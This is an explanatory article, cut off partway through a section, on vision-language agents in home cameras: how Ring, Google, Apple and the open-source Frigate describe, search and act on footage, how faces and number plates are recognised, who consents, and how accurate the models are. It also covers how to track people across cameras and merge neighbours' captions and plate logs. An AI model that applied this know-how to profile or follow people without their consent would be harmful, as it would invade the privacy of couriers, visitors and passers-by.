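# Vision agents on private cameras and the governance of ambient surveillance

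## What are vision agents on private cameras?

A vision agent is a program that describes pictures or video, answers questions about them in ordinary words, and uses other software to act on what it finds, for example by sending an alert. Such programs now work on private cameras, those owned by a household, business or association rather than the state. Doorbell cameras are the most familiar kind.

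A few years ago, a video doorbell recorded a clip when something moved in front of it, and the owner had to watch the clip to find out what it was. The doorbell can now send the owner's phone a written description, such as "a courier in a red jacket left a parcel." The owner can also ask later who came on Tuesday and get the matching clips. Often this takes no new hardware. Amazon offers written descriptions on every doorbell and camera that its Ring brand currently sells, so a visitor can't tell by looking at the device whether it only records or also describes what it records.

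### From recording to description

The earliest home cameras only recorded. A motion sensor triggered the camera, which saved a clip, and a person had to watch it to find out what it showed. Most owners didn't take the time to watch every clip, so much of the footage went unseen, which unintentionally gave the people in it some privacy.

Fixed-category detection removed some of that labour. Engineers trained neural networks on large numbers of labelled pictures until the software could sort new footage into a few categories (person, car, pet, parcel). Camera owners could then get phone alerts for people but not for cats. Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, says that every category took laborious training, and that the software could find nothing outside its list and often performed poorly even within it.

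The current generation uses vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. These models have learned from vast amounts of writing as well as from pictures, so they can recognise things that nobody trained them to find. Stanley gives the example of a model that has never processed a photograph of a zebra but might still recognise one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. Alerts have become more specific as a result; Google, in *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, contrasts its old label, "activity or animal detected", with a new description, "dog barking and digging in garden". Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reported that the descriptions have recently begun to cover sound too. Google lists nine kinds of sound, including footsteps, screaming and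 gunshots but not speech. The camera describes a sound only when something visible has already triggered a recording.

The old list of categories also limited the owner to requests the manufacturer had included. With an open-ended model, the owner writes the request. Stanley gives a harmless example ("text me if the dog jumps on the couch") and a harmful one ("alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood").

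Cost does little to limit the use of vision agents. Stanley puts the price of having Google's Gemini model analyse streamed video at roughly ten cents an hour. At that rate, watching one camera around the clock would cost about $72 a month, but a doorbell that records half an hour of clips a day would cost about $1.50. Reliability is a more serious limit. IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry, tested one security company's product and found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". That was one early product, but an owner can't tell from a fluent sentence which kind of result it is.

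### What an agent adds

A vision-language model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of a vision agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as an index of stored footage, phone notifications, a loudspeaker or a door lock.

Most owners first encounter vision agents through natural-language search, which lets them find footage by describing it in ordinary words. Google suggests queries like "When did the dog walker come by?" and "Unfamiliar visitor." If the owner has named a face, searching for that person returns every event in which the camera detected the face, including events with other people. Ring's version works by voice. According to Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*, the Alexa assistant can announce that "a pizza delivery man is at the front door" and fetch clips when the owner asks for them. Apple added written summaries and search to its Home app with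 iOS 27, the phone software it released in September 2026. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App*, the app also names people it recognises from the owner's photo library and joins clips from separate cameras when somebody walks from one to the next. Together, these functions amount to following a named person around a property with several cameras.

Amazon plans to have Ring's software learn a household's routines so that it alerts the owner only to unusual events. Such software has to keep a record of when people normally come and go. It also has to classify visitors as usual or unusual, and the owner may never look at the footage used to classify them.

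Consumer products still tend to let a person decide how to act on what the camera records. For example, when an owner previews a clip in Apple's app, it shows controls for the nearby lights, and the owner chooses whether to use them. But the same app already controls the cameras, lights and locks, so a company that wanted the model to operate them would mostly have to write software.

### How many homes have them, and who sells them

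The most recent figures come from a survey of 1,000 American adults by Reviews.org, a product review site, for a 2026 report. PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026) reports that 39% of households had a video doorbell and one in three had an outdoor smart camera. The market research firm Parks Associates gives a lower figure for doorbells in *Cameras at the Crossroads*, 27% of US households with internet access, or roughly 33 million homes. Its *New consumer research highlights rising interest in security services* gives 33% for smart cameras of all forms.

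The twelve-point gap between the two doorbell figures is too wide to be due to chance alone, since a random sample of 1,000 people should land within about three points of the truth. The firms may have reached different sorts of people or asked at different times. The lower figure is safer to rely on, and it still means about five doorbells on a street of twenty connected houses. Owning a doorbell doesn't mean using the new features, because companies charge for them. Google, for example, limits descriptions and search to subscribers to its Advanced plan.

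Anyone who walks down that street passes all five doorbells, whose owners may never have spoken to each other. This is called ambient surveillance, which means continuous monitoring by ordinary devices that have many owners and aren't aimed at anyone in particular.

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, leads the American market for video doorbells, according to Parks Associates. Google Nest is Google's line of cameras and doorbells, and Google's Gemini models write the descriptions for it. Apple Home is a software platform that connects household devices from many makers. *Apple unveils Apple Home Collection, a new lineup of smart home accessories* (MacDailyNews, 2026) reports that the range Apple announced for the platform in October 2026 includes four LG cameras that can recognise familiar faces. Flock Safety sells licence-plate-reading cameras to police departments and to private buyers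 such as businesses and homeowners' associations.

### Where the model runs

A model can run in the camera, on another machine in the home, or on a company's servers. Where it runs largely determines who else can see the footage.

Some cameras analyze video on a built-in chip. 9to5Mac describes Aqara's Camera Hub G350, which uses onboard AI to keep people and pets in the frame and can save video to a memory card or a storage drive on the home network. If the owner adds no cloud service, the footage doesn't have to leave the house, and only people with access to the card, the drive or the owner's account can watch it. Camera chips are small, though, and are better suited to detecting and tracking than to writing descriptions.

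A bigger machine in the home can take over the heavier processing. Apple's system is the best documented case. According to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, a camera that detects motion sends the clip over an encrypted local connection to a home hub, such as an Apple TV. The hub decrypts the clip and analyses the frames. If it finds a significant event, it encrypts the clip again with a new key and uploads it to Apple's servers. The key is end-to-end encrypted, so only the owner's devices can unlock it and Apple cannot view the footage. Apple's servers therefore store video that only machines at home have analysed, so where video is stored is a poor guide to where it is processed. Video can also be stored at home but analysed elsewhere. Consumer Reports recommends doorbells that store video at home to owners who want more control, but local storage protects footage from a company only as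 long as no feature sends frames out for analysis.

An owner can also run a model on a personal computer instead of using the manufacturer's software. This requires an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run offline and alter. A locally run model is one that runs on the camera, the recorder or the owner's computer, so no company needs to receive the footage.

Ring does most of its analysis on company servers. In written answers to questions about Familiar Faces, its face recognition feature, Ring (2025) stated that the processing happens "in the cloud, not on the device". A server must decrypt a video to describe it, so the company's machines have access to the footage, if only for a moment. In August 2026 Ring announced a new default that limits this access. Ring (2026) explains that it will encrypt each customer's videos with frequently changing keys, and that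 it will be able to unlock its own copy of those keys only inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a server, to run the features the customer has switched on. Amazon says Ring then deletes its copy, leaving the customer with the only one. This is better than holding the keys indefinitely, but customers still have to trust Ring to build and run the enclave as it promises.

Ring also lets owners turn on full end-to-end encryption. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* criticizes Ring for leaving the setting off by default and for disabling most of the camera's features when it is on. The review also found that Ring automatically enrols new customers in a 30-day trial of its AI plan, so a new doorbell starts out sending footage to the cloud for processing.

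A single product can also split its processing between home and cloud. Much of the analysis behind Apple's new summaries happens on the Apple TV, according to iDrop News' *Apple Intelligence Wakes HomeKit Secure Video from Its Timeline Nightmare*. But Cult of Mac's *How iOS 27 and tvOS 27 updates make your home smarter* reports that descriptions and searches also go through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests. Apple promises that it neither stores nor has access to the data there. That promise is much stronger than most cloud services make, but it is not equivalent to keeping footage in the house.

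### The parties, and whose consent counts

The owner buys the camera, accepts the terms and chooses the settings. The manufacturer builds the device and usually runs the service behind it. The model developer trains the vision-language model. Google is both manufacturer and developer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a particular owner exists. Police seek footage, sometimes through a police access programme, a standing arrangement that lets them request, receive or view video from private cameras. The person filmed is anyone a camera records who does not control it, such as a visitor, neighbour, courier or family member.

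The person filmed is the only one of these parties with no say in the arrangement. Google requires an adult administrator of the home to read and acknowledge a set of disclosures before the AI features start, but nobody shows them to the person who delivers the post. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) describes a delivery driver, who according to Amazon typically makes at least 150 stops a day. She cannot read 150 sets of terms, and refusing to walk up to the door would mean refusing the job.

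Callers have always accepted being seen, and a camera beside a door is no secret, so an owner can fairly defend watching visitors and perhaps recording them. Recognition is more intrusive. To tell whether a face belongs to someone on the owner's list, the software has to turn it into a faceprint, a list of numbers that it can compare with stored ones, and it has to do this to strangers as well as friends. The owner can agree to have their own face measured, but has no evident authority to agree on behalf of a courier. The wrong people also have the controls. Ring points out that users can delete any face profile at any time, but by "users" it means its customers, not the people in the profiles.

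SmarterArticles, citing a report by the technology site CNET, describes three proposed class actions that bring this question before American courts. The suits, one against Amazon and two against Google, allege that the companies' doorbells and cameras make faceprints of people who never agreed to it. The companies reply that the data is protected and stays on the device. In Ring's case, that is hard to reconcile with its own written answer from a year earlier, unless it has changed the system since.

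### The problem of control

Camera owners can hardly ask every passer-by for consent before a camera measures their face, so strict consent rules tend to make facial recognition unavailable. Ring, for example, does not offer its Familiar Faces feature to customers in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, and cites local legislation as the reason. Because Ring controls where the feature is available, the laws took effect without inspections of individual homes.

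Most controls on private cameras act through companies. Regulators fine companies that mishandle footage, courts order them to hand it over, and one firm's new encryption default protects millions of homes. Rules that do not act through a company often do not reach homeowners. Surveillance ordinances, the local laws that ban a surveillance technology or require public approval before its use, mainly bind public agencies. European data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, although a camera that films the street may not qualify.

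Most existing controls act through a company, which can suspend an account or change a regional setting. Neither is possible when an owner connects a camera to a home computer and runs an open-weight model there. This has advantages for privacy, because no company employee can watch the footage and police who want it have to go to the owner. It also means that any limit on what the software does with the face of a courier at the door depends on the owner. A biometric law may still apply, but someone would first have to find out what the computer was doing.

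## How does a model at home describe, search and act on footage?

A home vision agent passes footage through a series of programs, because running a large model on every second of video would take far more computing power than most homes have. The early programs are small and fast, and they filter out most of the video. The vision-language model comes near the end and receives only a few still images from each event.

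Frigate is the easiest system to examine from start to finish because it is open source and its developers publish detailed instructions. The free program turns an owner's computer into a recorder for home cameras. Version 0.15 added search by description, 0.16 added face and licence-plate recognition, and 0.17 added written summaries of events. Test versions of 0.18, released in the second half of 2026, include an agent that the owner can chat with. Search, descriptions and recognition all stay off until the owner turns them on.

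### From motion to a tracked object

When a courier walks up the path and leaves a parcel, a motion detector reacts first. It compares each frame with earlier ones to find the areas that have changed, which takes very little computing. Frigate uses the result to decide where in the frame to run the next program, an object detector, so the programs that need more computing rarely run on a quiet afternoon.

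The object detector is an older kind of neural network that recognises a fixed set of categories. It draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a label, such as "person", and a score. It doesn't need every frame. Frigate's *License Plate Recognition (LPR)* recommends five frames a second even for a camera that reads the plates of passing cars, or ten if the cars are fast. A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the software records a one-minute visit as one person who arrived at 14:10 and left at 14:11, instead of about 300 separate boxes at five frames a second.

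Every later step depends on these detections, according to Frigate's *Object Detectors*. If the detector misses the courier, Frigate writes no caption, makes no search entry and sends no alert, even though the video may still be on the disk. Frigate 0.18 partly remedies this by showing the owner clips of movement in which it found no object. It can also search for any movement inside an area the owner draws on the picture.

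### Choosing frames and writing the caption

Once the courier has gone, the software picks the frames to send to the vision-language model. According to Frigate's *Review Summaries*, the model gets at most 20 frames per event. By default these are small previews, 180 pixels high, though the owner can switch to 480-pixel frames from the recording. In a one-minute visit, 20 frames works out to one every three seconds, so somebody could pick up a parcel between two of them.

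Models can also misread the order of events in the frames they receive. Frigate's developers filmed a person carrying three bins to the kerb, one at a time. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, described a single trip on every attempt. The developers then added notes from the tracker to the frames, giving the elapsed time and when the person turned around or stopped, and Gemma consistently described several trips. Frigate sends fewer frames when it adds the notes, so a lack of frames can't explain the earlier error. Gemma had treated similar frames from separate trips as one trip. The developers report that Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gains little from the notes because it already handles such sequences well.

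Frigate sends the frames to the model with a written prompt and requires the answer in fixed fields, including a title, a narrative of the scene, a two-sentence summary for the phone alert, a confidence score and a threat level from 0 to 2. The default prompt defines the levels. A delivery between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. is level 0, and trying a door handle is level 1. An unidentified person in the driveway between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. is also level 1, whatever they are doing, so a neighbour the system doesn't recognise would be recorded as suspicious for looking for a lost cat there at midnight. Someone the system recognises gets level 0 at any hour, unless there is a weapon, violence or a break-in.

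Owners can also write their own instructions. A tutorial on a home automation forum, *Frigate + Generative IA (GenAI) + Telegram Notifications*, includes a prompt that directs the model towards "possible intent rather than just appearance" and gives loitering as an example. The stored description then combines the model's guess about a stranger's intentions with visible details such as the colour of their coat.

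### How a phrase finds a clip

An owner could search the captions for matching words, but a search for "parcel" would miss a caption that says "package". Embeddings solve this problem by representing each image or phrase as a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. Engineers train an embedding model on a huge set of captioned pictures, adjusting it until each picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. After training, the numbers for "man with a ladder" are close to those for pictures of men with ladders, including pictures nobody has labelled.

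According to Frigate's *Semantic Search*, the program makes an embedding (a list of numbers) from a small picture of each tracked object. It can also embed the written description, so a query can match either the picture or the text. Only a model trained for this kind of matching will work. Frigate's *Configuring Generative AI* warns that an ordinary chat model will also return embeddings when asked, but searches with them give poor matches and no error message.

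The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query embedding q and a clip embedding c, the formula is:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The top half, q · c, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The answer is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

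Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Say the query "courier with a parcel" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), and the recorder holds three clips:

| Clip | Embedding | q · c | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier at the door | (4, 3, 0) | 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Neighbour carrying shopping | (0, 3, 4) | 0 + 12 + 0 = 12 | 12 / 25 = 0.48 |
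| Cat on the wall | (4, −3, 0) | 12 − 12 + 0 = 0 | 0 / 25 = 0 |

Every list here has a length of 5, so the denominator is always 25. The software sorts the clips by score and shows the courier clip first. If it also applies a cut-off of 0.6, it hides the other two.

Plumerai, which sells vision software to camera makers, divides its search product in the same way. Whenever the camera records a clip, one program selects the frames and parts of frames that matter, and a second turns them into embeddings. When somebody searches, a third program embeds the query and a fourth compares it with the stored embeddings. A search through weeks of footage can take moments because the heavy computation is finished before the owner types anything.

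Developers also have to choose how much video each embedding covers. One embedding for a whole clip captures the general scene but can miss something that appears briefly. NVIDIA's *Visual Search* describes an alternative that returns a clip if any frame, or part of a frame, matches the query. This works well for distinctive objects such as a stop sign, but it requires a larger index because each clip needs many embeddings.

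An owner doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. In July, for example, they can use embeddings made in June to find out when a woman with a pushchair last walked past.

### From search to alert

Software can turn a search into an alert by saving the query and comparing every new clip with it. Frigate calls this a trigger. The owner supplies a reference picture or a description, sets a minimum similarity and chooses what happens when a new object meets that minimum. The developers describe 0.8 as strict, which gives fewer false alarms but may miss similar objects, and 0.6 as looser.

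Frigate's triggers compare pictures with pictures and text with text. The developers decided against triggers that compare a phrase with a picture, as the search box does, because the scores are too unstable and too close together. Suppose people in blue shirts score between 0.27 and 0.33 against the phrase "person with a blue shirt", while everyone else scores between 0.24 and 0.30. A ranked list would still show mostly people in blue shirts at the top, which is good enough for somebody scrolling through results. But an alert needs a single cut-off, and any cut-off low enough to catch everyone in a blue shirt would also catch many other people. The developers therefore suggest using a text search to find three to five good example pictures and making triggers from those.

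Another method is to ask a vision-language model the same question repeatedly as the video comes in. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) for its Live Video Alert software describe alerts written in ordinary language, up to four for each video stream, using small models such as InternVL2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. A model can answer questions that are hard to capture with an example picture, such as whether someone has left the gate open. But it has to run again for each answer, while comparing two embeddings takes a tiny fraction of a second.

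### Faces and number plates

Face recognition uses the same comparison on a smaller part of the picture. According to Frigate's *Face Recognition*, after the detector finds a person, a second program looks for a face and a third lines up its features. An embedding model then turns the face into a faceprint, which the software compares with the faceprints of people the owner has named. By default, the software labels a face "unknown" if it scores 0.8 or lower and names it only if it scores at least 0.9.

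Frigate recognises a face repeatedly while the person is in view and combines the results, giving more weight to larger, closer faces, so a run of "Tom, Tom, Sam, Tom, Tom" comes out as Tom. The software ignores faces that cover fewer than 750 pixels, or about 27 by 27, which excludes most distant ones. Night footage causes more confusion because the embedding models were trained on colour pictures, and infrared pictures are grey.

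Frigate's developers discuss the case of a delivery driver whom the system keeps mistaking for the owner. The owner can't teach the software that the driver is someone else, because it learns only from examples of who a person is. A higher match threshold would help with the driver but would also make the system fail to recognise the owner more often.

Frigate shows the owner the faces it has tried to recognise, and the owner can name a stranger's face on that screen. The developers suggest at least five to ten pictures per person for basic recognition, so a courier who delivers twice a week could unknowingly supply enough within a month or two.

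Number plates are simpler because the software reads the characters and stores them as text. The owner can name familiar cars, but Frigate also saves the plates of unknown ones, and its developers describe reading the plates of cars passing on the street as a common use.

### Acting through tools

The simplest action is to send the owner a message, which the forum tutorial does with Home Assistant, an open-source program that controls household devices. When Frigate finishes a description, it publishes the text on the home network. Home Assistant receives the text, fetches the event details, waits ten seconds for the video file to finish and sends the description and video to the owner's phone through the Telegram messaging service. Another rule turns the descriptions on when the owner leaves and arms the burglar alarm.

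The last step of such a rule can be almost any action that Home Assistant supports, such as playing a warning through a speaker or unlocking a door for someone the camera recognises. Unlocking a door is technically no harder than sending a message, but a false match that lets a stranger in is much more serious than a wrong caption on a phone.

In these examples the owner decides in advance what will happen, but with an agent the model chooses what to do next. Suppose the owner of a Frigate 0.18 system types "Did the courier come back after lunch?" Frigate sends the model the question and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request, perhaps to search for a person with a parcel after 13:00. Frigate runs the search and returns the results, and the model either requests another tool or writes an answer.

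Most of the tools only retrieve information, for example by finding similar objects or checking a live view. Two of them change what the cameras do, one by switching camera features on and off and the other by starting a monitoring job in which Frigate repeatedly runs a vision-language model on a live view. One typed sentence can therefore start continuous monitoring that the owner previously had to set up by hand.

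### The written record outlasts the video

A camera that records continuously at 2 megabits a second, a modest rate for high-definition video, produces 21.6 GB a day and about 7.9 TB a year. It fills a 512 GB memory card in less than 24 days.

Captions take up almost no space by comparison. At 300 bytes each, or about fifty words, 200 captions a day add up to 60 kilobytes a day and about 22 MB a year, the same space as 88 seconds of the video. Embeddings are bigger, at about 3 kilobytes for one with 768 numbers, a common size. Storing 200 a day takes roughly 224 MB a year, the same space as about 15 minutes of video.

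Most owners have to delete video within weeks to free up space, but the text takes up so little that they never have to delete it. The written record can therefore last for years after the video has gone, and a household that promises to delete footage after 30 days may still keep information on its visitors for much longer. Once the video is deleted, nobody can check the captions against it. If a caption describes a man testing car doors, nobody can later find out whether he was actually putting leaflets under windscreen wipers.

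The Telegram rule also leaves copies of the caption and the clip in a chat on another company's servers, where the recorder's deletion schedule has no effect.

### Where each product processes footage

Commercial systems use much the same steps as Frigate, but they run them in different places.

| Product | What it offers | Where the analysis runs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frigate | Captions, search, faces, plates, chat agent | The owner's computer, or a cloud model if the owner connects one | Free software; the owner supplies the hardware |
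| Reolink Elite Floodlight cameras | Natural-language search | The camera | No subscription |
| Plumerai Video Search | Natural-language search | The camera, the cloud or both | Depends on the system's design |
| Apple HomeKit Secure Video | Captions, search, names of known people | A hub in the home and Apple's Private Cloud Compute | iCloud+ plan and a recent iPhone |
| Gemini for Home | Captions, search, a summary every evening | Probably Google's servers | Google's Advanced plan |
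| Ring Video Search | Natural-language search | Ring's servers | Subscription; end-to-end encryption off |

Reolink's cameras show that on-device search now needs little equipment. CNX Software's *Reolink Floodlight 4K Smart PoE and WiFi 6 security cameras...* gives prices of $199.99 and $229.49 for the two models, which Reolink launched in January 2026. Both have a siren and a speaker and can save video to a memory card. CNX Software noticed that one model's data sheet didn't mention the search feature, but Reolink's product information confirmed it for both.

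A system described as running "on the camera" may run only partly there. In Plumerai's on-camera arrangement, the camera selects the frames and makes the embeddings, but the programs that handle the query typically run in the cloud. Those programs need the clip embeddings to compare with the query, so the embeddings have to leave the house even if the video doesn't. Anyone who has the embeddings and the matching text model can search them. Plumerai's query programs can also run on a phone or laptop, which avoids sending the embeddings to the cloud.

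Frigate can also send footage outside the home. The tutorial's author had no hardware that could run a vision-language model, so they connected Frigate to Google's Gemini, which means pictures from their cameras go to Google. Frigate also works with Ollama, a program for running models at home, but Ollama can forward requests to a cloud model even when Frigate's settings show a local address. If the model runs locally, the system works offline after downloading the files.

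According to MacRumors, Apple's new features require an iPhone 15 Pro or later, an Apple TV or HomePod speaker with current software, and an iCloud+ plan. The smallest plan covers one camera. Parks Associates notes that the search covers supported cameras from different manufacturers, so the owner no longer has to remember which brand of camera filmed an event.

Google doesn't specify in its help documents for Gemini for Home where footage is analyzed, but given the size of its Gemini models, this probably happens on Google's servers. The search relies at least partly on text, since Google describes it as a way to find events by their descriptions. Anything left out of a description may therefore be hard to find later.

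Ring has offered search the longest. In 2024, TechRadar's *Ring security cams get powerful AI upgrade...* reported a test version that used a vision-language model to match typed words to images. Ring's *Getting started with Video Search* lists the current restrictions. Search doesn't work with end-to-end encryption or on Ring devices that store video themselves, and customers in Illinois can't use it. Search covers only clips triggered by motion, even on a camera that records around the clock. Ring also screens queries for offensive content, which it can do because the queries pass through its servers.

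Under its new encryption default, Ring deletes its copy of a video's keys after 24 hours and can then no longer process the video on its own. A search for a red truck from last month must therefore use data that Ring computed before deleting the keys, unless the customer's app supplies them again. If Ring relies on stored data, its searchable index remains after it loses access to the video, much as captions on a home recorder remain after the footage is deleted.

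Few households have these features so far. Parks Associates found that 12% of American security system owners had smart video search and 10% had AI descriptions.

### What hardware a home needs

Detection needs the least computing power. Frigate's *Recommended hardware* rates a dedicated accelerator chip as about ten times faster than a computer's main processor. A copy of its documentation gives 5 to 10 milliseconds per detection for a small desktop computer with a Coral accelerator, which Frigate considers fast enough for several high-definition cameras. Even a Raspberry Pi, a bare circuit-board computer that hobbyists often use, can run detection with the help of an accelerator. Geerling's *Frigate with Hailo for object detection on a Raspberry Pi* explains how to set one up with an accelerator made by Hailo.

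According to Frigate, searching footage by description needs at least 8 GB of memory, works best with 16 GB and a graphics card, and is too much for a Raspberry Pi. Reading licence plates needs only 4 GB, and the smaller of Frigate's two face recognition models runs on an ordinary processor. A family computer from the past few years can therefore do all three without special equipment.

Generating captions takes the most computing power. Frigate's developers advise at least 8 GB of memory for models with 7 billion parameters, 16 GB for 13 billion and 24 GB for 33 billion. They consider an ordinary processor too slow to be practical, and recommend a graphics card or a Mac with an Apple-designed chip.

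Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, can now run on one good graphics card when compressed. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that accepts text, images and video and can call tools. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up more than 50 GB, too much for a consumer graphics card. Developers can shrink it by storing most parameters in about 4 bits, which makes it somewhat less accurate. LM Studio's *Qwen3.8* offers a compressed version as a 16.1 GB download and gives 16 GB of memory as the minimum. The images and text being processed also need memory, so a 24 GB card, which is expensive but sold to consumers, is a more comfortable fit. The model's licence allows commercial use.

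Qwen3.8 is much better than its predecessor at agent tasks. Qwen reports a rise from 63.9 to 84.3 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. But Frigate's developers find Qwen3.8 worse than the older Qwen3-VL at identifying small details, such as objects in people's hands. This is a weakness for a doorbell camera, because the owner often wants to know what a visitor is holding.

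Slow captions cause delays at busy times. If the computer needs 15 seconds for each caption, 200 captions take only 50 minutes over a day. But if somebody passes the camera every ten seconds for half an hour at the end of the school day, the system collects 180 events and describes only 120 of them. The other 60 are left waiting, which puts the latest alert 15 minutes behind. According to Frigate, requests that take tens of seconds can form a queue so long that descriptions appear to stop.

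Electricity is another reason to run the large model only when something happens. A graphics card that draws 300 watts while working would use about 90 kilowatt-hours a year for those daily 50 minutes, not counting the computer's idle consumption. The same card could monitor a live view all day and night, but it would use about 2,600 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of what an average American home consumes, and noticeably raise the owner's bill.

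The software is also still immature. In June 2026, Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) for Smart NVR, a recorder built partly on Frigate, warned that Frigate's generative features could be unstable and make event processing less reliable.

### Long-term memory and following people

A vision-language model can answer a question about last month's visitors only if the software puts the relevant records in its context window, which limits how much material it can process at once. Qwen3.8's window holds 262,144 tokens, the word fragments such models process. At about 75 tokens per caption, that is enough for some 3,500 captions, or 17 days at 200 captions a day. A year at that rate produces 73,000 captions.

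For longer periods the agent has to search the record and read only what it finds. This works well for questions that one clip can answer, such as when the plumber last came. It works poorly for questions about gradual changes, such as whether someone has started visiting more often, because the evidence is spread over hundreds of clips and no single search will return them all. Software could count visits separately, but it would need a reliable way to identify each visitor.

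Frigate can also write a report on suspicious activity over a chosen period, such as a holiday. It bases the report on the existing descriptions, not the images, so if a description presented three trips as one, the report will repeat the mistake.

Following a person from one camera to another is harder than tracking them within a single view, because the track ends when they leave the picture. The software can match faceprints if the second camera gets a clear view of the face. Otherwise it has to compare general appearance, including clothes, and that fails if the person changes their jacket or somebody else wears a similar one. Plumerai sells a tool that lets a user select one person and retrieve every clip of them from several cameras. Ring's search is more limited, and Ring warns that queries about specific people may return nothing.

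Neighbours who want to search their combined footage by embedding face a further obstacle, because embeddings from different models are incompatible. Frigate's developers warn that even two versions of the same company's model can't share an index. Neighbours with five brands of doorbell would have to run one model over all their footage first. Captions from different models can be combined because they are text. Five households could merge a year of captions into a file of about 110 MB, and if they had also saved number plates, they could look up when a particular car passed each home.

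## What can these models infer about people, and how often are they wrong?

Suppose a courier in a blue jacket limps up to a door and leaves a parcel. A vision-language model can describe the jacket, the limp and the parcel. It can also infer things the picture doesn't show, perhaps that the courier has a bad knee or earns little. The system around the model may also identify the courier, by name or as the same person who came on Tuesday. Researchers test these three abilities separately, and current models are much better at describing a jacket than at guessing income.

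Owners can catch some errors more easily than others. They can check a description of a blue jacket against the clip, if the clip still exists. But an owner who reads that a visitor is probably unwell usually can't find out whether it's true.

### Describing what is visible

The most recent evidence on home footage comes from Wyze, a home camera company. *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models for the company on 1,118 clips that owners had posted on its user forum. The clips last 19 seconds on average. Each model received one small frame per second, without sound, and answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions were about visible things, such as how many bears walked down a driveway. Others were about why something happened, what a person or animal was trying to do, or how the homeowner should respond.

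Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, answering 81.2% of the 2,254 questions correctly. The best open-weight model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, got 57.9%. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one good graphics card when compressed, got 51.0%.

| Task (% right) | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible details, such as colour or clothing | 89.2 | 81.9 | 69.9 |
| Type of animal, person or vehicle | 78.5 | 55.3 | 37.0 |
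| What changed during the clip | 92.4 | 77.1 | 72.3 |
| Counting | 66.1 | 46.5 | 32.2 |
| Cause of an event | 86.3 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Position in the scene | 71.7 | 50.2 | 38.4 |
| Order of events | 65.7 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| Intent | 87.2 | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| Evidence for the intent | 90.9 | 52.2 | 48.9 |
| What the homeowner should do | 89.5 | 55.0 | 49.1 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the lower figures are worse than they look. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. For Qwen3.8-27B's 32.2% on counting, k is about 0.10, so it could count correctly without guessing in roughly one question out of ten. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for Gemini 4 Argon.

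Everyday captions probably contain fewer mistakes than this. The researchers picked difficult clips, wrote wrong answers that differed from the right one in a single detail, and removed questions that models could answer without the video. They also set every model to its lowest level of reasoning. The ranking calls for some caution too, because two of the top four models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, helped draft the questions. Nine people then checked the facts against the footage, but the questions may still be easier for those models and related ones.

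Independent figures for finished products are harder to find. Stanley quotes no error rate from IPVM's product test.

### Invented events and misread scenes

A multiple-choice test can't show what a model would make up when it describes footage in its own words. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, had four systems list the events in 27 British police body-camera recordings and checked whether the footage supported each one. Of the events listed by the best system, which the researchers had built, 13.6% were unsupported. The unsupported share was 14.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29.5% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open-weight model that a police force could run on its own computers.

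The researchers also counted partly supported, uncertain and duplicate events as unsupported, so not all of those events were invented. Another AI model did the labelling, and it agreed with human checkers on 96 of 100 sample events. The recordings mostly show serious incidents, published by news outlets and filmed by cameras that move with the officer, so a model may well make fewer errors on footage from a fixed doorbell camera.

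The systems also failed to attribute between 27.7% and 47.6% of utterances to the right kind of speaker, such as an officer or a member of the public. A doorbell system that made a similar error could attribute a homeowner's threat to the visitor. All four systems were worst at detecting events when shouting or crowd noise dominated the recording.

*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,203 home-camera clips from YouTube and sorted the errors that 2024 models made. Some descriptions included things that weren't in the clip, and others left out the important event or misinterpreted it. The models also lacked context. A clip of a dog jumping around a person could show it playing with its owner or trying to fend off an intruder, and the picture alone may not show which. A sharper image wouldn't help, because the missing fact is whether the person lives there.

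Darkness presumably makes all of this worse, but it's unclear by how much. Almost half of the OpenHome questions concern night footage, but Wang and colleagues don't give separate scores for day and night. Most of the questions on counting and on recognising types of animal, person or vehicle come from night clips. The open-weight models did badly on both tasks, though these may be harder at any hour. Frigate's developers warn that face recognition gets worse on infrared footage.

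### Inferring what the picture doesn't show

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models infer personal facts from everyday videos. It used 508 videos that 58 people in China had already published on social media. The researchers asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba for each creator's gender, age, education, marital status, monthly income, location and occupation. Depending on the test, a model received the whole video, 15 frames from it or single frames. Sixty other people attempted the same task on ten videos each.

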